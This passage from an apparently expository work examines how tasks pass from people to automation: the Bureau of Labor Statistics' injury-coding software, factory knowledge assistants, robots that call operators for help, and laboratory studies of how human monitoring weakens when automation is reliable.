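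Five years into the handover, Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* described how to choose a confidence threshold for the software. For every threshold between 0 and 100 per cent, the method uses the software's code where its confidence exceeds the threshold and the human code otherwise. It then compares each resulting mixture with the gold standard and selects the threshold that gives the best overall quality.

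Suppose the software's confidence is between 0.5 and 0.6 for 60 of the 1,000 cases, and that it is right on 33 of them while the coders were right on 29. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 then removes four errors. A manager who sent a case with a confidence of 0.55 to a person would be choosing the answer more likely to be wrong. This procedure is the cost rule applied to a free but fallible worker, since the software acts wherever it is less likely to be wrong than the coder. A high share of automatic codes therefore doesn't imply high accuracy. Where people are right about half the time, as with events, the best threshold may be low, and many of the codes above it will be wrong.

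A difference of four cases in 60 could easily be due to chance, and a threshold chosen because it did best on 1,000 cases will probably do a little worse on the next 1,000. The procedure also works best when the software's confidence is calibrated. Measure reported that the software's predicted probabilities were approximately the true ones, but that finding holds only for cases like those in the test, and the gold standard in the 2017 paper consisted entirely of injuries from 2011.

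### Covid in 2020 and the new injury codes in 2023

In the 2020 survey, many employers reported cases of COVID-19, which did not exist when coders labelled the training data. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, people coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" because such cases were both new and common. The share of all codes assigned automatically fell from 85 to 66 per cent.

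The Bureau used a word list rather than the model's confidence to decide which of these cases to hand back. This was sensible because confidence is least reliable on cases unlike the training data. Measure had warned in 2013 that a model has no information about words that were missing from its training data. Its confidence can still be high if the other words in the report point strongly to an older illness. The rule is an example of Baum and Laux's anticipatory control.

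The table allows a rough estimate of how many cases the rule caught. If the software treated all other cases as it did in 2019, the falls in five of the six codes imply that 20 to 30 per cent of cases went to people because of covid, while the fall in event codes implies less than 10 per cent. The same cases cannot account for both, so something else probably changed that year too, such as the model or its threshold for events.

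The Bureau then added the coders' answers on covid cases to the training data for its next model, and the share of codes assigned automatically reached 92 per cent in 2021–22. Only the share for occupation codes stayed below its 2019 level, and the Bureau has not explained why. Handing the covid cases back to people worked as a second period of asking, in which they supplied the examples that the software lacked.

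With the 2023 data, the Bureau introduced a comprehensive revision of the injury classification it had used since 2011. A model trained on the old codes had learned to give answers that were no longer valid, even for familiar kinds of injury. Measure had warned in 2017 that a new classification might force the Bureau to return to manual coding until it had enough cases coded under the new system. He hoped that a neural network could carry over part of what it had learned, such as which words mean the same thing, and so need fewer new examples. The Bureau also planned to convert its existing training data to the new codes.

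Most injury codes were still assigned automatically in 2023, but the automatic share was lower than in 2022 for all five types of code. It fell from 95 to 72 per cent for nature of injury, from 95 to 82 for part of body, from 94 to 79 for secondary source, from 93 to 81 for event and from 92 to 84 for source. With 200,000 cases, people would have assigned about 10,000 nature codes in 2022 and 56,000 in 2023.

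The automated share of occupation codes rose from 83 to 89 per cent in the same year. Occupation has its own classification, which the injury revision did not change, so it provides a rough comparison. If employers' descriptions had become harder to read, or the Bureau had become less willing to automate in general, the occupation share should have fallen too. The new injury codes are therefore the most likely cause of the drop, but this is an inference, since the Bureau has not said why the shares fell. Even if the inference is right, the table does not show how the new codes lowered the shares. The software may have become less confident, or the Bureau may have raised its thresholds until it knew the new model better.

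In both years, people had noticed the change before the software processed the cases, because a pandemic and a new code book are hard to miss. A slow shift in how employers describe a common injury would come without such warning, and the figures would show cases going back to human coders only if the model's confidence happened to fall.

### What happens to the training data after a handover

The first loss is in the number of human answers. With 200,000 cases a year, people would once have assigned 200,000 nature codes. By 2022 they would have assigned 10,000, all for the cases on which the software was least confident. The software now receives almost no independent answers for common cases that look easy. If employers start using an old word for a new kind of machine, the software may keep assigning the old code with high confidence, and no coder will be asked for the right one.

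The second problem is that the software's own codes get into the data. For the 2017 paper, Measure used about 1.3 million cases from the 2011 to 2015 surveys. Coders had assigned most of the codes, but in the last two years the software assigned some, and coders only reviewed them. If the five surveys were the same size, the software had originally assigned about a sixth of the occupation codes in that data. The share is far higher in later surveys.

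The software's errors do more harm than the coders' errors because they are less scattered. Twenty coders who are unsure about a case may choose several different codes, but the software gives the same wrong code to every similar case. If a reviewer lets these errors through, the next model repeats them with more confidence, as Maes's calendar agent would if its user accepted suggestions too hastily. The EU AI Act has a rule about such feedback loops. This problem did not affect the gold standard because the experts who coded it never saw an earlier code.

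A suggestion can also change the answer of a coder who means to decide independently. *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2021) describes an experiment the Bureau planned in 2015 to measure this. Online workers would code the occupations in 24 invented cases. Some would see the software's suggestions before choosing, some only after giving their own answer, and a control group would see none. The instructions would tell some workers that the software was highly accurate and others that it was still prone to mistakes. In half the cases, the probabilities or ranks beside the codes would contradict the job described, for instance by placing "firefighter" last for someone who spends the day putting out fires.

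Kaplan explained that the Bureau's own coders were not used because there were too few of them and a bad first experience might have put them off later versions. The document is a plan without results, but it shows how to preserve useful data. If the coder answers before seeing the suggestion, the Bureau can store an independent answer and still let her correct a mistake afterwards. This takes as long as coding without help, so it suits a sample better than the whole survey. In any arrangement, the Bureau would need to record who assigned each code and what that person had already seen.

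### Acceptance rates and blind audits

Staff at the Bureau review all the software's predictions, according to Boon and colleagues. A person can therefore still check an automatic code before it enters the statistics, though in the corrective role that Baum and Laux describe. This kind of review also yields the share of the system's answers that reviewers accept, which managers may mistake for accuracy.

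Let p again be the share of answers that are right and c the catch rate. If reviewers never reject a right answer, they reject only the wrong ones they catch, a share of c(1 − p), and the acceptance rate is

1 − c(1 − p)

Suppose reviewers catch 14 per cent of the model's errors. If its accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent, the number of errors doubles, but the share of answers that reviewers accept falls only from 98.6 to 97.2 per cent. A manager could easily attribute that drop to an unusual month.

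A falling catch rate can completely hide a decline in the model's accuracy. If a model is 90 per cent accurate and reviewers catch 28 per cent of its errors, they accept 97.2 per cent of its answers. If accuracy then falls to 80 per cent and the reviewers become less careful, catching only 14 per cent of errors, the acceptance rate is still 97.2 per cent. If they stop reading and accept everything, the model appears to make no errors.

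An audit sample avoids this. Suppose the Bureau draws 400 cases at random from everything the software has coded, has experts code them blind, and finds that the software was right on 360. The estimate is 90 per cent, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 points either way. For a model that is right 80 per cent of the time the margin is about 4 points, so the audit would almost certainly tell the two apart. It also yields the catch rate. If the audit finds 10 per cent of the answers wrong before review and reviewers reject 1.4 per cent, all of them wrong, they are catching 14 per cent of the errors.

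At five minutes a case, 400 blind decisions take about 33 hours, or 100 hours with three experts per case. Those 100 hours are 0.5 per cent of the 20,000 that coding used to take. Using one ordinary coder per case would take less time but make the audit unreliable. The manual process got 68 per cent of occupations right, so a flawless model would score only 68 per cent in an audit that treated such codes as the truth. Settling disagreements between the experts takes additional time, but without that step the audit would measure agreement rather than accuracy.

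A random sample of 400 is also too small for rare cases. A type of injury that makes up 1 per cent of the survey will appear about four times, and most of the 1,400 source codes won't appear at all. After a change such as a new classification, an office would have to draw extra cases from the codes it has reason to doubt and weight the results accordingly.

Measure recommended holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the software in case something unexpected happened. He didn't specify a sample size, and the Bureau's account of the autocoder includes neither audit results nor an accuracy figure for the transformer it has used since 2021. Boon and colleagues report that the Bureau tests each model against a gold standard before deployment. This can keep a bad model from being used, but a test on old cases cannot show how accurately the model codes this year's injuries.

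### What happened to the coders

Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* has the fullest account of what the staff did next, given by Measure, who built the software. He said in 2019 that automation had given staff more time to contact companies whose responses the Bureau needed and to review the coded results. He thought they had seen the software as a tool that helped them do their jobs better. The official quoted by Federal News Network likewise described a move from low-value to high-value work.

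Neither account includes a coder's own view or the number of coders before and after. The Bureau has been more specific about the time saved on another survey, in which households keep a diary of their spending. Boon and colleagues report that clerks used to take eight weeks to key and code a month's 30,000 entries, and misclassified 11.8 per cent of them. With software that assigns most codes and flags doubtful ones for a person to check, the Bureau expected to cut processing time by 73 per cent at the same accuracy. Boon and colleagues do not say what the clerks would do with the time saved.

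No published evidence shows whether the injury coders have lost skill. Both hand-backs depended on the coders, who had to code the covid cases in 2020 and assign the additional injury codes in 2023. In 2020, many of them may still have had the skill they built before 2014, like the former manual operators in Bainbridge's plants. A coder hired in 2019 would have seen mainly the cases the software could not settle. The 2023 revision required a different ability, because even experienced coders had to learn new codes, and their knowledge of the old ones could help or mislead them.

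The Bureau could compare coders who learned the job before the handover with those who learned it afterwards by repeating a test from the 2014 paper. In that test, trained coders recoded 1,000 cases without seeing the original codes, and their answers matched those codes for 64 per cent of occupations and 48 per cent of events. Today's coders would recode a fresh set of cases, and the Bureau would check their answers against an adjudicated gold standard.

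## Factory assistants and robots that learn from their operators

The Bureau of Labor Statistics had hundreds of thousands of coded cases on file when it began its handover. Most factories have no such record of what their operators know. An operator who clears a jam rarely writes down how she did it, and some of her skill is manual and hard to put into words. To learn from her, a system has to have her describe what she did or record her while she does it.

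### CLAICA: collecting operators' know-how

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating CLAICA*, Kernan Freire, Niforatos and colleagues (2023) present an assistant that asks for descriptions. They developed CLAICA (Continuously Learning AI Cognitive Assistant) with a detergent producer. One of the company's production lines broke down up to 30 times in an eight-hour shift, and the operators had no time to document many of the problems. New operators learned almost entirely from experienced colleagues, so the company lost knowledge whenever an experienced operator left.

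Workers chat with CLAICA in a browser on a phone or laptop. When an operator reports a problem she has solved, it asks her to describe the symptoms, the cause and the solution. It then searches her text for machine parts, their condition, error codes and the steps she took. If it can't find a machine part among the symptoms, it asks her to name one. CLAICA also reads live data from the line, so it can offer the current error codes as buttons. When she shares machine settings, it fills in the product and the settings, asks her to confirm them, and invites her to say whether they are safe or risky.

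CLAICA stores the answers in a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. Suppose an operator reports that labels came out crooked because a roller was loose, and that she tightened it. CLAICA records the crooked labels as an event, with a "caused by" link to the loose roller and a "solved by" link to the tightening. It also links these events to the machine parts involved. When a colleague on another shift describes crooked labels, CLAICA can follow the links to the solution.

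CLAICA makes recommendations only when a worker asks for help with a problem, settings for a product or instructions for a task. It shows no more than three results, ranked by factors such as their age and the ratings from 1 to 5 that colleagues have given them. If a worker rates a machine setting 1, CLAICA withdraws it immediately and sends it to a knowledge manager for review. CLAICA therefore asks and suggests, but never acts on a machine. It uses ratings where Maes and Horvitz used confidence, but ratings only record what colleagues thought of a setting, so a popular setting can still be wrong for today's batch.

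In the cost rule, the value of an answer (v) partly made up for the minute the clerk spent giving it. With CLAICA, the operator spends the minute and a colleague gets most of the value. Kernan Freire and colleagues add that workers who share what they know may become less valuable to the company, and it is unclear who owns the knowledge afterwards. The factory introduced a bonus for the workers who shared the most high-quality knowledge in a month. Shift leaders thought even experts could benefit from suggestions, but the operators disagreed and were proud of not needing instructions.

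Only 12 of the 83 people in the user study worked in a factory; the others were researchers in human-computer interaction and master's students. Each had about ten minutes for eight tasks, such as finding instructions or sharing new machine settings. On a usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the factory employees gave CLAICA an average of 74 and the others gave it 49, although the employees took longer (a median of 503 seconds against 381). Kernan Freire and colleagues suggest that the employees may have favoured a tool designed for them, or compared it with worse software they used at work. People who had watched a five-minute training video gave lower scores than those who had not (45 against 60), but the two groups took part at different times and places. Nearly a quarter of the written comments were about CLAICA failing to understand what people typed.

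The participants only exchanged messages with CLAICA and did not have to act on its advice, even on the simulated production line, so the study can't show whether the advice would have solved a problem or taught anyone anything. Kernan Freire and colleagues worried that workers could rely too much on its recommendations and suggested that CLAICA might ask open questions to make them think.

### Sharing assembly tasks with a robot

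An operator who follows CLAICA's advice still does the work herself. With a collaborative robot, or cobot, an arm designed to work beside people without a fence, she can hand over whole steps. Schmidbauer (2022) argues in *Adaptive task sharing between humans and cobots* that the usual ways of dividing work between people and machines lead to monotony, fewer opportunities to learn and a decline in competence. Her method assigns a task in advance only if the worker has to do it or the robot has to do it. The worker can keep the remaining tasks, called "shareables", or give them to the robot.

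In a master's thesis at TU Wien, *Enhancing adaptive task sharing between a human and robot considering workplace learning*, Wendelin (2023) added a dashboard to the software for this method. The dashboard shows how a change in the allocation affects time, costs and the worker's learning. Wendelin demonstrated it on the 18-step assembly of a timing relay. Four steps required a person, one went to the robot on ergonomic grounds, and either could do the other 13. That makes 8,192 (2¹³) possible allocations, which helps explain why Hader, Wendelin and Schlund (2024) say in *Improving Human-Robot Interaction Through Decision Support and Workplace-Based Learning* that workers struggle to find the best one.

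For a batch of 100 relays, the fastest and cheapest allocation gave the worker all 13 steps that either she or the robot could do. She needs about 2.5 seconds to place a circuit board in the test fixture, while the robot needs 22. With this allocation, her 17 steps take about 27 seconds per relay and the robot's single step takes 16.

The dashboard also estimates how well the worker has learned each step. A formula predicts how her time will fall with practice, based on the difficulty of the movements, the type of instructions and personal details such as her experience, age and finger speed. In one test case, a 21-year-old with no assembly experience would have to place the circuit board 1,963 times, about an hour and a half of work, to reach the target time. The software can prevent the worker from giving a step to the robot until she reaches that time. This rule makes the handover depend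 on the worker's skill, whereas Maes, Horvitz and the Bureau all made it depend on how good the system was.

The rule helps her acquire a skill but not keep it. The formula has no term for forgetting, so the number of repetitions she still needs can only go down. If she learned a step in March and gave it to the robot in April, in December the dashboard would still count it as learned.

Wendelin tested the dashboard online with 51 people, only two of whom were workers. The test used no robot, so a five-second pause replaced each robot step. Participants rated the dashboard's usability at 76 out of 100, compared with 86 for a simpler earlier version in a separate study. The test did not measure whether anyone learned an assembly step. The robot does not learn from the worker, since someone has to program each of its steps or guide the arm through it.

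### Robots that learn from interventions

Other robots learn from demonstrations. An operator steers the arm through a task a few dozen times, and a model, called the robot's policy, learns to predict her next movement from the camera images. If the robot makes a small mistake, it may end up in a position that none of the demonstrations included. Its next movement is then likely to be worse, and the errors compound.

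DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, was an early answer to this problem. The robot acts on its current policy, an expert provides the right action for the situations it gets into, and the policy is trained on the old and new examples together. After several rounds, the examples also cover the robot's own mistakes. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) note in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that DAgger requires frequent corrections. In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version from 2019, a supervisor decides when to take over. This reduces the number of corrections, but the supervisor has to watch the robot all the time.

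Newer systems leave the call for help to the robot, in a loop with five steps:

1. The robot carries out the task with its current policy.
2. Software estimates how uncertain the policy is, or checks whether the run is going wrong.
3. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the robot calls a person.
4. The person takes control and corrects the robot.
5. The policy retrains on the correction and the earlier examples, and the robot tries again.

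If the retraining works, the robot calls its operator less often. It acts on its own in most runs and asks in the rest, with no suggest mode in between. The new training data may include the robot's own movements, much as the Bureau's training data came to include codes assigned by its software, although a robot's mistake, such as dropping a mug, is easier to notice than a wrong code.

A rule for when to ask for help may work no better than asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H had a simulated robot arm ask for help only when its learning stalled or got worse. The arm learned to pick up a cube in every test, with about half as many requests as an arm that always asked. Without any help, the success rate was 61 per cent. But an arm that asked at random also succeeded every time, with slightly fewer requests. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H think this is because the task was so simple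 that help was useful at almost any point.

### ARMADA: calling a person when a run goes wrong

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv et al., 2025) describes a system in which several robots work at once and share a pool of operators. Its failure detector, FLOAT, measures how far the current run is from the closest demonstration. It uses a technique called optimal transport, which matches the policy's encodings of the two sequences of camera images so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. A brief odd movement therefore adds less to the distance than a lasting departure from the demonstration.

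The threshold comes from successful runs. If it is set at the 95th percentile, the robot calls for help when its run is further from the demonstrations than 95 per cent of the successful runs were. FLOAT's distance measures how unusual a run is, not how likely it is to succeed, so it is not a confidence in the sense of the cost rule. A robot that takes unusually long to grasp a mug can trigger a false alarm even if it then hangs the mug correctly.

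Each call joins a queue, and an idle operator takes the oldest one. The robot then rewinds to a position from before the trouble started, while a person restores the scene, for instance by putting spilled marbles back into the cup. The operator therefore starts from a situation she can still rescue, which gives the policy a useful correction to learn from. Starting there may also make taking over easier for her, but Yu and colleagues did not test that.

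Researchers tested ARMADA on four tasks (pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging up a mug, putting a mango into a drawer and folding a towel), starting with 50 demonstrations of each. Over three evaluation rounds, with retraining after the first and second, ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an earlier system that needs a person to watch full time. ARMADA's success rate also improved more than four times as much as Sirius's.

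ARMADA started with a higher intervention rate because rewinding requires human help, so it had more room to improve. In an invented example, a system whose rate falls 23.3 points, from 60 per cent to 36.7, still needs more help than one whose rate falls 8.8 points, from 40 per cent to 31.2. A factory deciding how many operators to employ should therefore look at the final rate.

Failures that produce no call to the operator also matter. Yu and colleagues report that FLOAT is nearly 95 per cent accurate on average across the four tasks. Their accuracy figure averages the share of failed runs with a warning and the share of successful runs without one. In a further comparison on the mug task, FLOAT gave a warning in only 78 per cent of failed runs, even counting late warnings, and raised a false alarm in 18 per cent of successful ones. With Sirius, a person watching could notice the other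 22 per cent of failures, but an operator busy with another robot would probably miss them.

Even after retraining, the robots still misjudged how a mug was turned or how deeply they had gripped a cup. Yu and colleagues think corrections alone cannot fix such errors of perception. The robots still need the operator's help in these cases, though it does little to train them.

An operator may stay just as busy when each robot calls her less often, because the company can give her more robots. If she looks after three robots that each need her 30 per cent of the time, she is busy for 90 per cent of her shift. If retraining reduces their need to 10 per cent, she can look after nine robots and be just as busy. Yu and colleagues see this as a benefit. She would get plenty of practice at rescuing failed runs, but would rarely do the task from start to finish.

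### Asking for clarification or a demonstration

A robot can be uncertain both about what its operator wants, as LookOut was, and about whether its own output is right, as the works department's classifier was. If an operator says "put the block in the hole" and there are two holes, she only has to say which one. But if the robot can't fit the block into either hole, she has to show it how. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) proposes a way for robots to tell these situations apart, called uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS).

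Before it moves, the robot generates ten possible plans. A model trained on the robot's past runs predicts what the cameras would show under each plan, and a vision-language model describes each predicted outcome. The system merges identical descriptions and presents the resulting options to a vision-language model as a multiple-choice question that includes "none of the above". The model gives every option a probability, and the robot keeps the options above a cutoff. It acts if only one plan remains, asks a question if several options remain, and requests a demonstration if only "none of the above" remains. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the cutoff is 0.2.

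| Instruction | Left hole | Right hole | None | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use the left hole" | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | Acts |
| "Use one of the holes" | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | Asks which one |
| "Use the middle hole" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Requests a demonstration |

Sometimes the robot needs both an answer and a demonstration from the operator. Suppose she says "the hole on my dominant-hand side" and all ten plans lead to the hole on the right. The robot has no information about which hand is dominant, so it keeps "right hole" and "none of the above" as options and asks her. If she is left-handed, only "none of the above" remains, and the robot requests a demonstration.

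The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that does not require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. Yuan and colleagues collected 80 examples, each a scene with an instruction, and marked all the correct options at each stage of the task. Each example's score is 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave any correct option. To include all the correct options at least 85 per cent of the time, they took the 69th lowest of the 80 scores (81 × 0.85, rounded up). If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

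The guarantee applies on average to new cases that resemble the 80 examples. It also assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct. In the tests, the instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, whereas the operators at the detergent factory used several names for the same machine. A poorly calibrated model also makes the method less useful, because the robot keeps too many options and asks unnecessary questions.

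Yuan and colleagues compared UPS with HG-DAgger and with EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot calls for help when several versions of its policy disagree. They measured the share of steps that a person controlled in each run and averaged it over all runs.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup into a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Inserting a block into a hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
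| Placing a nut on a peg (simulation) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

A question counts as one step, however long the person takes to answer. This hardly affects the comparison with EnsembleDAgger, but it could reverse the result against HG-DAgger on the block task. The difference there is 0.01, which would be three steps if a run lasted 300. If the robot asked a question in half the runs and each question counted as ten steps, UPS would lose its lead. However, HG-DAgger's rate leaves out the time the supervisor spends watching.

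Calibration and questions prevented many errors on the cup task. Forewarn, an earlier system without them, carried out a wrong action in 8 of 20 trials with ambiguous instructions, compared with 2 of 20 for UPS before retraining. Over all 40 trials, including those with clear instructions, UPS succeeded in 30, carried out a wrong action in 3 and asked for help in 7. After retraining on the corrections, it succeeded in 34 trials, carried out a wrong action in 6 and never asked for help.

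These numbers are too small to show that retraining made wrong actions more common. But they do show how an intervention rate can mislead, because it falls both when the robot learns a task and when it fails without calling for help. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate the cutoff after retraining because the policy has changed. A factory would also have to count the failures where the robot didn't call for help.

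### The operator's ability to step in

The tests of ARMADA and UPS measured the robots' performance but not the operators' skill. They were also short. ARMADA's towel-folding robots worked in 20-minute rounds, and each UPS evaluation consisted of 40 trials per task. In sessions like these, a few attentive people are ready to help with a task they know well. A falling intervention rate can show that the robot has improved, provided its success rate also rises, but it doesn't show that the same people could still step in after a year of rarely being called.

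Each way of deciding when to intervene leaves the operator with a problem Bainbridge described. With HG-DAgger she has to keep watching the robot, and with ARMADA she has to take over a robot she hasn't been following.

A factory could measure a worker's skill with data that the robots already produce. For every call, the factory could record how long she takes to gain control and whether her first attempt succeeds, and compare these results with the number of calls she has had in recent months. If the robots also gave her a few ordinary runs at random, the factory could see whether she can still do the whole task. It could then extend Wendelin's rule so that a step goes back to the worker when she no longer reaches the target time.

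## Monitoring experiments: how checking weakens when the machine is reliable

Psychologists have measured how carefully people check a machine that is usually right, often with a flight simulation on a desktop computer. The best-known results come from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In that study, 40 people worked through four half-hour sessions of the simulation while software did one of the jobs and sometimes failed. The share of those failures that a participant noticed is the laboratory counterpart of the catch rate.

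### The gauge-watching task

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the first of the two experiments. Twenty-four adults each sat at a screen with three windows. In one they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre, and in another they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The third window showed four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer moved away from its normal position. Usually the software detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the key for that gauge.

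The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the pumps, but also warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed. For half of them, the software's reliability was constant, and it detected either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

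The steady and alternating groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in every later block, and the gap grew. After the fourth block, people with alternating software caught more than 80 per cent of its failures. People with steady software caught about 32 per cent on average, although participants caught over 75 per cent of malfunctions when they watched the gauges without any software.

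When the software's reliability was constant, its level made no significant difference to how closely people checked it. People whose software missed seven malfunctions in every block were about as inattentive as people whose software missed two. So people stopped checking a machine that behaved consistently, even when it was rather bad. This differs somewhat from the usual summary of this research, that people stop checking a reliable machine. But only about six people worked at each constant rate, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

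Parasuraman and his colleagues had predicted the difference between steady and alternating software. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that each similar encounter reinforces this view. Software whose reliability keeps changing makes it harder to form a fixed view. The alternating group was more vigilant and still did about as well with the joystick and the pumps. Frequent failures alone don't explain its vigilance, because the people whose software missed seven in every block had more of them.

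For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the software's detection. People who had worked with steady software then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the alternating group did.

Suppose people catch 32 per cent of the malfunctions that the software misses, whether it steadily detects 14 out of 16 or only 9. At the higher rate, person and software together catch 14 + 0.32 × 2, or about 14.6, which is just over 91 per cent. At the lower rate, they catch 9 + 0.32 × 7, or about 11.2, which is 70 per cent. People working alone catch about 75 per cent. A mediocre assistant can therefore be slightly worse than none, because people relax about as much as they would with a good one.

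In the second experiment of 1993, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability was steady. People who did all three jobs by hand also coped reasonably well. Monitoring lapsed when participants had other work to do and software handled the gauges. A plausible reason is that the circle drifts as soon as someone neglects the joystick, while a glance at automated gauges usually reveals nothing to do.

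Professional experience reduced the problem but did not remove it. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) collects conference papers from the same line of research, including one that compares 8 pilots with 12 non-pilots. The pilots caught about 70 per cent of malfunctions when working by hand and about 55 per cent of those the software missed. Their detection rate fell less than that of the original participants, but eight pilots are too few to say how much less.

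### Returning the task for ten minutes

If people pay less attention while a task stays automated, briefly giving it back to them might restore their attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested this with three half-hour sessions of the same simulation. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes, then returned them to the software. Members of a second group took over only if they had been missing too many failures. A control group left the gauges to the software throughout.

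During the first 40 minutes with the software, all the groups missed most of its failures. After the ten minutes of manual control, both hand-back groups caught significantly more failures than the control group. Morrison's collection gives figures for an experiment of the same design with 18 people who were not pilots. In the groups that had the hand-back, the average detection rate rose from about 35 per cent to about 62 per cent, which still left more than a third of the failures undetected. Pilots also improved after the hand-back.

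The experiment followed participants for 40 minutes after the hand-back, and the benefit was fading by the end of that period. In a later experiment, the researchers returned the gauges to people twice, in the fifth and eighth of twelve ten-minute blocks. Detection was better overall after these hand-backs than before them. The researchers took this as a sign that regular hand-backs could keep attention up indefinitely, but a two-hour session is weak evidence for that.

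For the works department, the timing matters more than the size of the effect. These experiments give no reason to expect that an hour of ordinary reports on Friday would make the clerk read the software's suggestions more carefully the next Wednesday. To keep her attentive, the department would probably have to return cases to her several times a day. If it followed the second experiment and had her work by hand for ten minutes after every twenty with the software, she would do a third of the work herself. That would use up much of the time the department hoped to save.

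Returning the gauges to everyone on a fixed schedule seems to be enough, since it worked about as well as returning them only to people who were doing badly. This is convenient for an office. The experimenters knew who had missed each failure because they had planted them all, but a department would have to find the errors its clerks had let through before it could single out the inattentive ones.

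Very short hand-backs may not improve later monitoring. In *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) gave 54 students the gauges for five minutes at a time, at intervals of roughly 20 minutes. The software was 30, 60 or 90 per cent reliable. Students detected more malfunctions while they had the gauges, but the improvement did not carry over to the periods that followed. Five minutes may be too short, or the earlier experiments, with their small groups, may have overstated how well a hand-back works.

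Switching between manual and automatic control too often may also hurt performance. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, people or the computer could hand the joystick task to software for two minutes at a time, and performance was worse in sessions with more switches. The analysis was preliminary, and people who were struggling may have called on the software more often. The 1992 report used longer periods. Participants did a job by hand for ten minutes, left it to software for ten and took it back for ten, four times over, and were not significantly worse when they took it back.

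In all these experiments, people watched for something the software had overlooked. The clerk judges one suggestion at a time, which is closer to what people did in a 2026 study of permission prompts for coding agents. The gauge experiments give the department reason to try a hand-back, but they can't establish how many minutes or reports it should involve.

### What happens as the system does more of the job

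The gauge experiments varied how reliable the software was, but not how much of the job it did. In 2014, Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had more authority over the same function, or if it also took over later functions such as making a decision and carrying it out.

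For each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated and calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of the results. A value of 1 means every increase in automation came with a higher score, and −1 means every increase came with a lower one. The table gives the averages. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening in the system.

| Measure | Average correlation with more automation | Effect |
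|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 | Better |
| Performance when the person has to take over | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload | −0.24 | Lighter |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | Poorer |

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Of the four results, the gain in routine performance is the best supported. The loss of situation awareness is only just significant at the 5 per cent level, and the reduction in workload just misses it. Because the method uses ranks, it shows only the direction of each effect, so an experiment in which people took over slightly less well counts as much as one in which they failed badly.

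The losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. This matters for the step from asking to suggesting. While the classifier only extracts the address and highlights the words "water" and "road", the clerk still has to work out which crew to send. Once the software fills in "blocked drain", it has chosen the crew, and she only has to agree. The meta-analysis suggests that much of the damage to her awareness may already have happened before the software starts to act without her, which is the step managers tend to worry about most.

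### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Few of the 18 experiments involved professionals doing realistic work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The crews followed test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, guided by a computerised system that had a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. During this work, a valve failed to close.

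According to Wickens and colleagues' summary of the results, crews with more automation handled the failure no worse and had better situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems. In their exchange with Kaber, they had already argued more generally that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should derive design principles from observing complex systems instead of trying to predict how people will perform.

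Wickens and colleagues reply that this failure does not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what people do when the automation is wrong. The valve broke, but the software that guided the operators kept working, and it is not surprising that a working assistant helps people deal with a broken valve. In the works department, this would be like testing the clerk on a burst water main that the classifier had correctly identified, rather than on a request it had misclassified.

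They have four further objections. Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance after the failure. They assessed situation awareness by asking which plant readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Finally, the operators' own ratings suggested that more automation did leave them less involved.

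The objection about the valve convincingly shows that the study does not refute the lumberjack effect. But there is still little evidence for the effect from professionals at work, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence for complex settings remains ambiguous. Sorting reports is a fairly simple task, so Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about complex systems apply less to the clerk. However, she would use the classifier for years, while participants in the gauge experiments used their software for two hours at most.

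### How often a person should look

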